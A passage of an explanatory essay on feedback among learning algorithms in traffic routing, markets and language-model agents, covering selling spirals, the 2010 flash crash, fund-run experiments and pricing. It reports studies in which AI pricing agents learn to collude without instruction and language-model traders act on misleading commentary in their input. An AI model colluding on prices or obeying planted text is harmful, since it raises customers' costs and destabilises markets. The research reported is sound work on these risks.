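a = 2η(1 + L) × the average squared difference between the two features.

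Collective influence plays the same role here as the number of drivers did in the road example. If the features are not too strongly correlated, the rule has a cycle of length three and is Li–Yorke chaotic above some level of L, which Piliouras and Yu call the carrying capacity. They could not reuse the proof for roads unchanged, because the equilibrium moves as L grows. The lemma behind the theorem excludes the case in which both features have the same average square. This case corresponds to the two identical roads, where chaos never occurred.

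The two theorems are compatible. Developers who know L can choose a low enough learning rate, but any fixed rate eventually becomes too high if developers keep adding models.

In their simulations the two features have variances of 3 and 7, which puts the equilibrium at p = 0.7 and makes a equal to 20η(1 + L). With η = 0.05 and L = 14, a is 15. From a start of 20 per cent, the weight on the first feature then runs

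20, 100, 84, 39, 98, 47, 96, 34, …

The stability limit for two roads with the same equilibrium was about 9.5, so at this learning rate the models settle if L is below about 8.5. If each model has an influence of 0.3, a system of 28 models settles, but adding a 29th pushes it over the limit. Just above the limit, the system repeats a two-round cycle and is not yet chaotic.

Because real developers estimate slopes from limited data, Piliouras and Yu repeated the simulations with slopes estimated from 10 or 100 data points. The runs with small learning rates still converged, and the run with L = 14 remained erratic. An erratic path doesn't prove chaos when the inputs are noisy, but sampling noise didn't make the other runs erratic, so it is unlikely to be the main cause in the L = 14 run.

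The assumption that all the models start alike is less restrictive than it sounds. In the simulation, any two models learn from the same outcome, so the gap between their log-odds shrinks every round, by up to a quarter. Starting with different models would therefore not protect this market for long.

### How limits on the weights lead to chaos

The coast-road forecasts also become unstable, but they are easy to predict. With four apps, the error changes sign and grows by 20 per cent every weekend, and it can do so forever because nothing limits the forecasts. In Piliouras and Yu's model, p must stay between 0 and 1. When influence is large, each round still pushes nearby values of p apart around the equilibrium, but a value that moves too far has to come back. This repeated stretching and folding mixes the starting points until two that began close together may be anywhere in the range.

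If the four apps only cut off their forecasts at 0 and 1, they would alternate between the two forever. The multiplicative rule produces more varied behaviour because it changes p only slightly when p is close to 0 or 1. A model can therefore stay near an extreme for one round or several, like the drivers who stayed on a jammed road.

The chaos theorem depends only on the sum of the λs, so it also applies to a single very influential model. In the coast-road example, one app with an influence of 1.2 is as unstable as four with 0.3 each. But the owner of that single app could measure the full effect of its forecasts and take smaller steps. With four owners, each measures only a quarter of the combined effect, and an owner who takes smaller steps alone loses some short-term accuracy while the others benefit from the calmer traffic.

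### Which models affect which

Adding up influence makes sense when every model acts on one shared outcome. In other cases, each model has its own data, which only some of the others affect. Narang and colleagues gave a general treatment in 2023, and Farina and Perdomo summarise its main condition. Each model has a factor εβ/γ, as in the single-learner theorem, but ε now measures how much that model's data respond to all the models. Retraining converges if the squares of these factors add up to less than 1, which gets harder to satisfy as more models are added.

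A player might also take its own influence on the data into account, which leads to a Nash equilibrium instead of a stable one. *Towards Performatively Stable Equilibria in Decision-Dependent Games for Arbitrary Data Distribution Maps* (2025) describes a method by Narang and colleagues in which players learn to do this by alternating between improving their models and fitting a formula for how the data respond. Existing methods of this kind assume that the response is linear.

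Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *The Reflexivity Threshold*, track each connection separately in a matrix whose entries give the most that a change in one model can move another model's next refit. The spectral radius of the matrix is the factor by which a disturbance grows or shrinks per round in the long run if it keeps passing through these connections at full strength. If it is below 1, retraining converges to a single stable set of models from any starting point. The table below compares the two conditions for nine models with simple squared losses and connections of strength 0.5, and a value below 1 guarantees that retraining settles.

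| Connections | Spectral radius | Narang and colleagues' measure |
|---|---|---|
| Each model affects only the next, and the last affects none | 0 | 1.41 |
| Each model affects only the next, in a closed ring | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Every model affects every model, including itself | 4.5 | 4.5 |

The chain in the first row settles because it contains no loop, just as the fly book's price would have stayed constant if one seller had followed a different book. But a disturbance can still grow as it passes along the chain. With connections of strength 2, an error of one unit in the first model would become an error of 256 units in the ninth before it disappeared. Mahrous and Di Pietro likewise warn that errors can grow for a while even when the spectral radius is below 1.

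For spectral radii above 1, the result shows only that learning can fail. It rests on a constructed case with two possible versions of the world, whose equilibria are far apart and whose data are so noisy that no learner can reliably tell which version it is in. At a spectral radius of 1.01, this uncertainty lasts for at least 50 rounds, and losses build up steadily whatever learning rule the models use. Sharing data wouldn't help, because even a central learner who saw everyone's data would fail. Other systems above 1 may settle easily. If one model pushes an outcome up by 0.8 for each unit it predicts and another pushes it down by 0.8, the spectral radius is 1.6, because the matrix records only the size of each effect. But the two effects cancel once the models agree, which happens after one refit.

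The connections are also hard to measure. Each entry describes how one developer's model would change if another developer deployed a different one. A market crash may change both models at once and make them look connected when they aren't. *Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction* (2026) develops statistical methods for quantifying uncertainty in such settings, but Mahrous and Di Pietro leave it to future work to test whether an estimated spectral radius predicts real instability.

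### Stability without a limit on influence

Farina and Perdomo's result about mixtures of models does not require such measurements, and they extend it to any number of developers with any amount of influence. If every developer uses a no-regret algorithm, the record of the models they deployed together, treated as a mixture, is stable, meaning that no developer would have done noticeably better by using one fixed model throughout.

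The four apps on the coast road show how this can work. If each app forecasts the average saving over all past weekends, instead of the latest saving, the forecasts run

0, 1, 0.40, 0.44, 0.45, …

and settle near 0.45. Each new weekend counts for less in the average, so the apps take ever smaller steps, which soon fall below the limit of 2/(1 + L). The drawback is slow adaptation. If a new tunnel opened after 100 weekends, the average would take years to reflect it.

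The theorem is consistent with Piliouras and Yu's. Multiplicative weights with a fixed learning rate can fail to have low regret when the feedback is strong, as it did in heavy traffic. Even when regret is low, the theorem doesn't guarantee that the latest models have settled.

### Competing for users and their data

Models can also affect each other by attracting different users. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) distinguishes competitive settings, such as universities with separate admissions models, from cooperative ones, such as healthcare providers that develop a model together from their separate data. In a competitive setting, a service usually learns only from the people who choose it.

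Competing models can each come to specialise in a different group of users, as an invented example shows. Suppose that a dictation app has a single setting between 0 and 1. It works best at 0 for the 60 per cent of speakers with one accent and at 1 for the other 40 per cent, and a speaker's loss is the squared distance from their best setting. An app that served everyone would settle at 0.4, with losses of 0.16 for the first group and 0.36 for the second. Now suppose that two apps compete, starting at 0.39 and 0.41. The first group prefers the first app and the second group prefers the second. As each app retrains on its own users, the first moves to 0 and the second to 1, so everyone's loss falls to zero.

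A tiny initial difference decided which app serves which group, another case of path dependence. Competition helped everyone here, but it left each app with no recordings of the other group. If the second app closed, its users would have to switch to the first, which had specialised in the other accent, and their loss would be 1 instead of 0.36.

Better predictions can also leave users worse off. Suppose that three companies each run a news app that opens with either sport or politics, and each company wants as many users as possible. Of 100 users, 60 want sport and 40 want politics. Each user chooses at random among the apps that show what they want, or among all three if none does. If all three apps showed sport, each would get about 33 users, so one would do better by switching to politics and getting all 40 users who want it. Two apps would then show sport, one would show politics, and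 all 100 users would get what they want.

The apps then learn users' ages, which improves their predictions:

| | Want sport | Want politics |
|---|---|---|
| 50 younger users | 45 | 5 |
| 50 older users | 15 | 35 |

An app can now predict correctly for 80 users instead of 60. If all three apps show an age group the same topic, each gets nearly 17 of its users, while an app that served the minority would get only 5 or 15, depending on the group. All three therefore show sport to the young and politics to the old. Each app has become more accurate, but the number of users who can get what they want from at least one app has fallen from 100 to 80. An app would still serve any minority that made up more than a third of its age group.

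### What happens as more drivers follow apps

Navigation apps match several assumptions of these models. Different companies' forecasts affect traffic on the same roads, and their combined effect grows with the number of drivers who follow the advice. A forecast that a route will be fast also tends to make it slower, because drivers switch to it.

Traffic researchers observed the resulting oscillations long before smartphones. *Using microsimulation feedback for trip adaptation for realistic traffic in Dallas*, from 1997, describes a program that simulated the city's traffic, re-routed some of the trips and ran the simulation again. When two routes were similar, the re-routed trips swung between them from one run to the next. The swings were weaker when the program distorted the travel times each driver saw by up to 30 per cent. When the swings became too strong, the researchers discarded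 the latest set of routes and re-routed a smaller percentage of trips, which has the same effect as lowering the learning rate.

In *Routing Apps May Deteriorate Performance in Traffic Networks*, Bianchin and Pasqualetti (2020) find similar oscillations in a mathematical model of real-time routing. If routing apps are widely used, drivers can keep switching between highways as they try to save time. Bianchin and Pasqualetti propose regulating how quickly travellers react.

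Delay makes overreaction more likely. On the coast road, if news of each forecast's error arrives one weekend late, the largest safe step falls from 2/(1 + L) to 1/(1 + L), or from 0.91 to 0.45 for four apps. *Obscuring digital route choice information prevents delay-induced congestion* (2021) finds that delayed information can make traffic swing between two routes. It suggests averaging travel times over a longer period or having fewer vehicles follow the recommendations. In the coast-road example, averaging makes the steps smaller and having fewer followers lowers L.

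Apps can also make traffic worse without making it unstable. Toso, Frasca and Kibangou (2023), in *Potential detrimental effects of real-time route recommendations in traffic networks*, model two routes with limited capacity, where some drivers follow an app and the rest split between them in fixed proportions. Toso and colleagues prove that this traffic always settles. But if many drivers use the app and follow it closely, the average journey can take longer, and part of the traffic can get stuck in a growing queue at the entrance, even though the two routes together have room for everyone.

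*The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services* (2024) simulates traffic in Florence, Milan and Rome using GPS data, road maps and routes from Bing Maps, Google Maps, Mapbox and TomTom. Randomly chosen vehicles follow the recommended routes. In light traffic, the services reduce carbon dioxide emissions. In heavy traffic, they reduce emissions when few drivers use them, but as more drivers do, the reduction shrinks, disappears or becomes an increase.

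*A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) describes a simulation in which emissions were lower when about half of drivers followed recommendations than when very few or very many did. In another simulation, of congested traffic, carbon dioxide emissions fell by up to 10 per cent when 90 per cent of drivers followed routes chosen to reduce pollution. What the app is designed to minimise may therefore matter as much as how many people use it. In a simulation of Salt Lake City based on Google Maps data, drivers who followed the app saved an average of 6.5 per cent of their travel time. The figure excludes other drivers, who may have gained or lost time.

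These results support the idea that an app's effect depends on how many drivers follow apps in total. They are much weaker evidence for chaos, because the simulated drivers respond to current traffic within minutes or hours, whereas Piliouras and Yu's theorem concerns models that change their own weights after each round. The theorem also assumes a common learning rate and full simultaneous updates, while real companies use different methods and update at different times, and many drivers ignore the advice. Emissions and average travel times can't distinguish an oscillation from a bad equilibrium, because either can raise them. Minute-by-minute records of the flow on competing routes would show whether the jam moves back and forth between them, as in an oscillation, or stays where it is, as in a bad equilibrium.

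## Learning algorithms in markets

Trading programs built separately by different firms will often buy or sell at the same moment if they have learned from similar data and have similar goals. This is a correlated response, similar to the way rival navigation apps can jam a road because they all react to the same traffic. In a market, the response also creates feedback, because the trades move the price that all the programs react to.

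### A selling spiral

Suppose ten investment firms each have a program that sells $30 million of shares for every 1 per cent the market falls, and every $500 million of sales pushes the market down another 1 per cent. Bad news then lowers the market by 2 per cent.

| Round | Shares the programs sell | Further fall | Total fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | None | 2.00% | 2.00% |
| 1 | $600 million | 1.20% | 3.20% |
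| 2 | $360 million | 0.72% | 3.92% |
| 3 | $216 million | 0.43% | 4.35% |
| 4 | $130 million | 0.26% | 4.61% |

The ten programs together sell $300 million for each 1 per cent the market falls, and it takes $500 million of selling to push the market down 1 per cent, so each fall is 0.6 times as large as the one before. Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, calls this factor the loop gain. If it is below 1, a first fall of s grows towards a total of s/(1 − loop gain). Here, the news causes a first fall of 2 per cent, and the total approaches 5 per cent.

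A firm that tested its program alone would find a loop gain of 0.06, which turns a 2 per cent fall in price into a fall of 2.13 per cent. With fifteen such firms, the gain is 0.9 and the same initial fall grows to 20 per cent. With seventeen, the gain is above 1, and the selling continues until the programs run out of shares or someone else starts buying.

Selling as prices fall can be sensible for an individual investor. Suppose a client has $100 and never wants to have less than $80. One version of a strategy called portfolio insurance takes the $20 difference and keeps three times that amount, $60, in shares. If share prices fall by 10 per cent, the shares are worth $54 and the client has $94. The difference is now $14, so the strategy keeps only $42 in shares and sells the other $12 worth. According to figures Kohli cites, between $60 billion and $90 billion of shares were managed using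 formulas that called for selling as prices fell in October 1987, when the US stock market crashed.

Real spirals are probably less explosive than this example. In Kohli's main model, a sale four times as large moves the price only twice as far, a pattern that researchers have found for large orders, so the loop gain shrinks as selling increases. But the gain is higher in a volatile market, where the same sale moves the price further.

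### The flash crash

On 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour. The crash briefly erased nearly $1 trillion of market value, according to *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026). The staffs of two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission, reconstructed the events in a report that September, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*.

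Prices were already falling that day because of worries about Greek debt. At 2.32 in the afternoon, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. The sale, worth about $4.1 billion, was meant to protect the company against a fall in the shares it owned. The program aimed to sell a number of contracts equal to 9 per cent of those traded in the previous minute, whatever the price.

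High-frequency traders, whose programs trade many times a second and seldom hold anything for long, bought many of the first contracts. At 2.41 they began selling heavily, and the price fell by about 3 per cent in four minutes. Few other buyers were left, so the fast traders traded contracts back and forth with each other. In fourteen seconds just after 2.45 they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of all trading in that time, but bought only about 200 more than they sold.

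This trading also sped up the mutual fund's program, which sold faster when volume was high. A program that sells 9 per cent of the previous minute's volume accelerates if each contract it sells leads to more than about eleven contracts of trading in the next minute.

At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. Buyers returned, and the price began to recover. But many individual shares kept falling for several minutes because firms that normally bought them had paused their trading programs. Some shares sold for a cent and others for $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at least 60 per cent above or below the shares' recent prices.

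Researchers disagree about how much the fast traders were to blame. Kirilenko, Kyle, Samadi and Tuzun examined records of every E-mini trade that day and on the three days before. In *The Flash Crash* (2017), they report that the fast traders did not change their pattern of trading when prices fell. In an earlier version, they concluded that these traders had made the crash worse but had not triggered it. The two findings are compatible, because a pattern of trading that is harmless on a quiet day can amplify a fall when someone is selling a very large amount.

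The mutual fund's role in the crash is also open to question. By the regulators' own account, its program had sold only about 35,000 contracts before the pause and sold the rest while prices were recovering. In 2016 a London trader, Navinder Sarao, pleaded guilty to fraud and to placing large orders that he meant to cancel. US prosecutors said his orders had contributed to the crash.

Most of these programs were not learning systems. The fund's program followed a fixed formula, as the Amazon textbook sellers did, and the fast traders' programs mostly followed rules that people had written and tuned. The crash shows how quickly feedback between programs can move a market, but not what happens when the programs learn their own rules.

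### Thirty investors and a fund

The European Central Bank (ECB) has published an experiment on that question. In *Ex Machina*, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues used two kinds of program to play investors deciding whether to withdraw their money from a mutual fund. Some were Q-learners, which learn by trial and error, keeping a running estimate of the reward from each action. The others were copies of a large language model, which read a description of the situation and reasoned about it.

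The fund has 50 investors with one share each, and 30 of them can act. An investor can redeem the share now for 1, or stay and receive a later payment. That payment depends on θ, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how well the fund's investments are doing. The fund must sell assets at a loss to pay those who redeem, so if W investors redeem, each one who stays gets

2θ × (50 − 1.25W)/(50 − W).

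With θ at 0.6, the best choice depends on what the other 29 do:

| Others who redeem | Payment for redeeming | Payment for staying |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.20 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 1.13 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 29 | 1.00 | 0.79 |

Everyone staying and everyone redeeming are therefore both Nash equilibria, as they are for any θ between 0.5 and about 0.77. Below that range, redeeming is best whatever the others do, and above it, staying is best.

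Anand and colleagues then added the risk of default. In this version, θ is the probability that the fund's investments pay off, and investors who stay get nothing if the investments fail. The average payment for staying is the same as before, so investors who care only about the average payment should behave as they did without the risk. In a third version, each investor sees only a private, slightly inaccurate estimate of θ.

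| Version | Q-learners | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| No default risk | All redeem below about 0.56 and all stay above it | Disagree between 0.5 and 0.77 |
| Default risk | Redeem up to about 0.85 | Almost the same as without the risk |
| Private, inaccurate estimates of θ | Redeem more than theory predicts | Close to the theory |

The Q-learners' excess redemptions under default risk are large and expensive. At θ = 0.8, investors get 1 by redeeming but would get 1.6 on average if they all stayed, so the run costs them more than a third of that return. Even an investor who knew that all the others would redeem would do slightly better by staying, which would pay 1.05 on average.

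### Why losses teach the Q-learners to run

After a Q-learner has stayed, it updates its estimate of what staying pays:

new estimate = 0.9 × old estimate + 0.1 × latest payment.

If θ is 0.8 and everyone stays, the payment is 2 four times out of five and otherwise 0, so the estimate fluctuates around 1.6. Five defaults in a row reduce it from 1.6 to 0.94, below the certain payment of 1 for redeeming. The chance that any given five payments are all defaults is only 1 in 3,125, but training lasts 500,000 rounds.

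From then on the learner redeems, so it gets no new evidence about staying. Anand and colleagues call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that sits on a hot stove lid will never again sit on a cold one. Similarly, the policing program got no data from the district where it sent no patrols.

The learners occasionally try actions at random, which could correct the error. But these trials become rarer as training goes on, and other investors' decisions make them less informative. A default affects everyone who stayed, so all their estimates fall at once. Once the others redeem, staying pays only 1.31 even when the investments succeed. A learner that tries staying then earns 1.05 on average, which is barely enough to make it return to that choice.

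Slower learning postpones the run. If each new payment counted for 1 per cent of the estimate instead of 10, it would take 47 defaults in a row to reduce 1.6 to below 1. Anand and colleagues tested several learning rates. The slowest learners were still staying when training ended, but the researchers expect that they too would eventually run. Reducing the loss helps more. When investors who stayed got 0.75 after a default instead of nothing, with the average payment unchanged, the point at which the learners stopped redeeming fell by about 0.2. When the fund could also run out of cash, that point rose to about 0.95.

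The result depends on the assumption that the learners gradually stop trying random actions. Anand and colleagues acknowledge that constant exploration would make the estimates more accurate, but consider it unrealistic because experimenting costs money. Their learners also start with no knowledge of how funds work, which is an extreme case. The experiment is therefore good evidence that this mechanism can cause a run, but it doesn't reliably show how often real trading programs would start one.

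### Why the language models disagreed

The language-model investors were 30 separate copies of DeepSeek's R1, each with the same instructions. They had no past losses to learn from, and they handled default risk by calculating the average payment. They also calculated almost exactly how many others would have to redeem before it was no longer worthwhile to stay invested. At θ = 0.55, for example, the theoretical answer is 13.3 and theirs averaged 13.6.

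The agents disagreed about what the others would do. Some stayed because they expected everyone to choose the outcome that was best for the group. Others redeemed because they expected the rest to make the safe choice, treated both choices as equally likely, or prepared for the worst. Neither theory nor the instructions offered a way to choose between the two equilibria, so tiny numerical differences between runs of the same model were enough to change its reasoning. A forecaster who knew the model, the instructions and θ still could not have predicted how many would redeem.

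Private estimates of θ reduced this disagreement, because all 30 then reasoned that investors with an estimate below some threshold would redeem. Fewer of the models chose the equivalent of redeeming when the instructions did not mention a fund or money.

Anand and colleagues inferred beliefs from the models' written reasoning, which may not show how a model reached its decision. Kohli cites a 2025 study by Yan and colleagues in which trading agents' stated reasoning did not reliably reflect how they made decisions. The redemptions themselves don't depend on how the models' reasoning is interpreted.

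Language models acting as depositors can cause bank runs. Fu, Xu and Ren (2026), in *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*, tested seven models as depositors in a simulated bank, which failed in 77 per cent of simulations. Each simulation had 15 depositors and lasted up to twelve rounds. Each withdrawal weakened the bank, and the remaining depositors saw its condition one round later. In the ECB experiment, by contrast, each model decided only once, so it could not react to earlier withdrawals.

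The design of the bank simulation may also have made failure more likely. Each depositor gave a probability of withdrawing, and the program used it to decide at random whether the depositor withdrew. A depositor that gives a probability of 5 per cent every round has a 46 per cent chance of withdrawing at some point in twelve rounds, so about seven of fifteen such depositors would withdraw. Fu and colleagues also chose the bank's finances so that it could either survive or fail. For both reasons, the 77 per cent failure rate is not an estimate for real banks. The comparison of rules is more informative. The failure rate fell to 26 per cent when depositors could form a coalition whose members promised not to withdraw.

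### When different firms use the same models

Every run of these language-model simulations used copies of a single model. Real firms can choose among several models, which might make their decisions more independent. Ross and colleagues tested this by giving seven models 64 trading scenarios. They removed the part of each model's response explained by the gap between price and true value, then compared what was left.

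These remaining responses were correlated, and more strongly among more capable models. Whether two models came from the same company made no clear difference. If a single model's response has variance σ² and any two models have a correlation of ρ, the average of N models has a variance of

ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/N.

Adding models shrinks only the second term. In the experiment, σ² was 0.021 and the first term was 0.010, so ten models would reduce the variance to about 0.011, and a thousand would reduce it only to about 0.010. The link with capability is less certain than the reported significance suggests, because all 21 pairs came from the same seven models.

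Agreement among language models made prices more accurate when the models were right. In a simulation by Ross and colleagues of a market with one share, prices followed the share's true value more closely as language models replaced traders who bought and sold at random. But when every model also read commentary claiming that its estimate of the share's value was 25 to 30 per cent too high, pricing errors rose to five to seven times those of the random traders. The commentary told the models to trade on the lower value, so this partly tests how readily they follow bad instructions. The study used only three runs per condition and mostly small models.

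Kohli's simulation gives a reason to study more than the language models behind automated advisers. It has many clients, whose advisers together hold 5 per cent of the market in the standard case. Each adviser gets its opinions from one of a few language models, and many also follow automatic rules that sell shares when prices become volatile or the client's losses exceed 15 per cent.

Replacing one dominant model provider with ten equal ones had almost no effect on the worst market-wide falls. An adviser acting on an opinion usually sells one share and buys another, which barely moves the market as a whole, whereas the automatic rules sell everything at once. Giving clients different settings for these rules reduced the worst falls by 52 per cent, and spreading trades over five days reduced them by 24 per cent.

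A greater variety of models did help when something went wrong at a single provider. A false pessimistic signal to the dominant provider's model lowered the market by 1.05 per cent, compared with 0.19 per cent when the provider was one of ten equals. Kohli, an independent researcher working alone, modelled the advisers as rule-following programs, not actual language models. The simulation also leaves out investors who would buy when the advisers' selling made shares cheap, and whose purchases could soften the falls.

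### Prices that settle too high

Pricing programs can do harm even when their behavior is stable. Automated bidders in an advertising auction may cycle through bids forever, but programs that learn to set prices often settle at a level nobody asked for. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello let Q-learners set prices for competing firms in a simulated market. Each program received the previous round's prices and was designed to maximize its profit over time. Nobody instructed the programs to cooperate, and they could communicate only through their prices.

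In experiments by Calvano and colleagues, pricing programs learned to charge more than the competitive price. On a scale where 0 is the profit under competition and 100 is the profit of a monopoly, profits reached about 85 with two firms, about 64 with three and about 56 with four. When one program was forced to cut its price for a single round, its rival cut its price too, and both returned to high prices over the next several rounds.

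An invented example shows why such a response keeps prices up. Suppose that two petrol stations each earn $1,000 a day if both charge a high price and $600 if both charge a low one. A station that undercuts the other earns $1,300 that day. If the other then charges the low price for three days, and the first station has to match it, its total for the four days is

$1,300 + 3 × $600 = $3,100,

compared with $4,000 if it had left its price alone. A program can learn this from its own earnings without any concept of an agreement. Winston Dou, a finance professor at Wharton, told Knowledge at Wharton that pricing algorithms can learn to coordinate "without any form of agreement, communication, or even intention".

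The best-known evidence from a real market comes from Germany, where pricing software for petrol stations became widely available in 2017. Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu, in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, had no list of the stations that used it, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in how a station set its prices, such as more frequent adjustments. Stations without local competitors did not raise their margins after adopting the software. In areas with two stations, margins didn't change if only one adopted it, but rose by about 28 per cent if both did, according to the 2020 version of the study. The increase began about a year after both had adopted, which is consistent with the programs needing time to learn.

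This pattern is hard to explain if the software only helps stations judge demand, because that would also benefit a station with no competitor. However, the study inferred which stations used the software and could not observe what the programs did. It also cannot rule out that managers chose settings that discouraged price cuts.

### Strategy or poor exploration?

Some economists doubt that Q-learners learn to punish price cuts. *Artificial Intelligence: Can Seemingly Collusive Outcomes Be Avoided?* (Abada and Lambin, 2023) shows that high prices can also result from poor exploration. A program may try a low price while its rival happens to be charging an even lower one, earn little, and avoid low prices from then on, even once undercutting its rival would be profitable.

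This is the hot stove effect again, with a different result. *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) calls collusion on prices a "win-win" for the programs and the run on the fund a "lose-lose". In both cases the learners stop trying an option that once went badly. Sellers stop undercutting rivals, so they all gain from each other's caution while their customers pay higher prices. Investors stop keeping their money in the fund, and they all lose.

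A Wharton study of simulated share trading, described in Fortune (2025), found that trading bots became cautious in two ways. Some avoided aggressive trades because they had learned that such trades could make the market more volatile. Others avoided any strategy that had once led to a loss, which the study called "artificial stupidity". Both kinds earned more in the long run.

How long prices would stay high depends on why they are high. If the cause is poor exploration, a competitor with a better program can gain by undercutting, and prices should fall. If programs respond to every price cut by cutting their own prices, a better program will learn to keep its price high. The forced price cut in Calvano and colleagues' experiment is evidence that programs in their market punish undercutting, but it doesn't show that every learner with high prices does the same.

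Another objection is that the programs learn slowly. Calvano and colleagues' programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to settle. A shop that changed its prices every hour would need about 57 years to complete 500,000 rounds. A firm could train its program in a simulation first, but the program would then learn to respond to a simulated rival instead of the real one.

Language models weaken this objection because they need no such training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had language models set prices in a repeated market game. The models quickly reached prices above the competitive level, and small changes in the wording of their instructions affected how high the prices were. Fu and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Ren and colleagues that found collusion among language-model agents in simulated financial societies. These results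 come from simulations, in which no new competitor can enter the market and customers respond according to a formula. But they show that a firm could end up with collusive prices after giving its program an ordinary instruction, such as to maximise long-run profit.

### What regulators expect

Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, considers market-wide instability more a future risk than a present one. In her June 2026 speech *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026), she said that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, but that this could change quickly. She warned that if agents respond similarly to the same trigger, they could amplify volatility when markets are already under stress.

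The ECB article by Anand and colleagues attributes 60 to 70 per cent of share trading in the United States and other major markets to algorithms based on machine learning. This does not contradict Breeden, who was talking about agents that devise and carry out their own strategies. A program can use machine learning to predict the next price movement and still trade within limits that people have set.

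A parliamentary committee had accused the Bank of England of a "wait-and-see" approach to AI. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that Breeden rejected the accusation in a letter published in April, saying that the Bank was running simulations and would test AI agents for herding. She said in her speech that the Bank was working with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements to find out which features of an agent's design cause herding.

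The Bank's Financial Policy Committee has also warned that trading programs might learn that volatility is profitable and act to increase it, according to Gizmodo. This would be worse than a correlated response, because a program would gain from the spiral it had started. Jonathan Hall, a member of the committee, had earlier discussed similar dangers in a 2024 speech, *Monsters in the deep?*, and argued that firms should test and monitor such programs closely.

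### Pauses, kill switches and variety

Breeden mentions circuit breakers and kill switches as possible safeguards. A circuit breaker pauses trading after a large fall, so that people can find out what happened and buyers can return. For example, the five-second pause in May 2010 interrupted a feedback loop that worked in fractions of a second. Anand and colleagues also recommend circuit breakers, partly because the breakers work even when no one knows what kind of program is selling.

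But circuit breakers act late. The market-wide breaker for US shares takes effect only after a fall of 7 per cent, so the ten firms at the start of this section could turn a fall of 2 per cent into one of 5 per cent without triggering it. A breaker can also encourage selling, because investors hurry to get out before trading stops. In January 2016, China introduced one that closed the stock market for the day after a fall of 7 per cent. It closed the market twice in four days, and the authorities then suspended it. A pause also doesn't change what programs have learned, so the ECB's Q-learners would go back to redeeming as soon as it ended.

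A kill switch shuts down a particular program, so it is most useful when that program is malfunctioning. In 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $400 million in about 45 minutes, and a quick shutdown would have prevented most of the loss. In a correlated sell-off, however, every program may be working as its owner intended, so it is less clear which ones to stop. Shutting down programs that buy can make matters worse, as it did for individual shares in the flash crash.

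Another option is to cap the agents' total trading in advance. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) recommends this on the grounds that adding more agents that use the same model does not spread the risk. In Kohli's simulation, the tightest cap reduced the worst falls by 59 per cent, but it restricted trading on more than half of all days. Combining a looser cap with slower trading and more varied selling rules reduced the worst falls by 63 per cent, and the cap took effect on fewer than 1 per cent of days.

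*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* also recommends using different models. The evidence from Ross and colleagues and from Kohli suggests that this protects the market against a fault in one model but does much less against a general sell-off. Varying the selling rules looks more promising. Suppose that ten programs each sell $150 million of shares once the market has fallen by a set amount, and that each sale lowers the market by a further 0.3 per cent. If all ten sell at a fall of 2 per cent, bad news that lowers the market by 2 per cent leads to a total fall of 5 per cent. If the first sells at 2 per cent, the second at 3, the third at 4 and so on, the same news causes only the first to sell, and the total fall is 2.3 per cent.

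The gap between levels must be larger than the fall caused by a single sale, or each sale will trigger the next. The benefit also nearly disappears in a severe shock. If the news alone lowers the market by 8 per cent, seven of the ten programs sell immediately, their sales trigger two more, and the total fall is 10.7 per cent instead of 11.

No firm can check alone whether its selling rules differ enough from everyone else's, because its rivals keep theirs secret. Anand and colleagues want regulators to collect data on the types of AI that investors use and how they were trained. Kohli proposes that firms report only their combined trades, through a method that hides each firm's contribution. In 240 simulated markets, an index combining these totals with market volatility and the effect of trades on prices explained 56 per cent of the variation in later sell-offs, while the concentration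 of model providers explained none. Regulators cannot yet repeat this test on a real market because, as Kohli notes, large-scale data on agents' trading do not exist.

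## Networks of language-model agents

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model chooses actions, such as sending a message or setting a price. Pricing programs that learned by trial and error needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to settle on a strategy, but a language-model agent can change its behaviour after reading one new sentence. That sentence may come from another agent when agents read each other's output.

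### Adapting by reading

A language model's context is the text it works from each time it produces output. An agent's context normally contains a prompt (instructions from its developer or user) and a record of recent events, such as its rivals' latest prices. Some agents also save notes and reload them later. The model's parameters usually change only when the developer releases a new version. Hammond and colleagues note that adapting through context and prompts can change behaviour even faster than training does.

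Language-model agents break several assumptions behind the theorems about learning in games. With multiplicative weights, anyone who knows the learning rate and the payoffs can calculate the next round. A language-model agent has no fixed learning rate, so a loss of $100 may change its behaviour a great deal or not at all, depending on how the prompt describes the loss and what else is in the context. It can also forget abruptly, since an agent that sees only the last five rounds gives earlier ones no weight. Hart and Mas-Colell's impossibility theorem covers learners that don't use each other's payoffs, but a prompt can include everyone's.

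The formal definitions of chaos don't fit well either. They compare starting points that can be arbitrarily close together, but two different texts differ by at least one token, the word or piece of a word that a language model produces at each step. If the agents have limited contexts, receive no outside input and always choose the most likely token, the group has only finitely many possible states, so it must eventually return to an earlier one and repeat the same sequence forever. There are so many states that this repetition would take longer than a human lifetime to appear. Still, an experiment on such a group can show at most that small differences grow for a while.

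### Equilibrium, cooperation and habit

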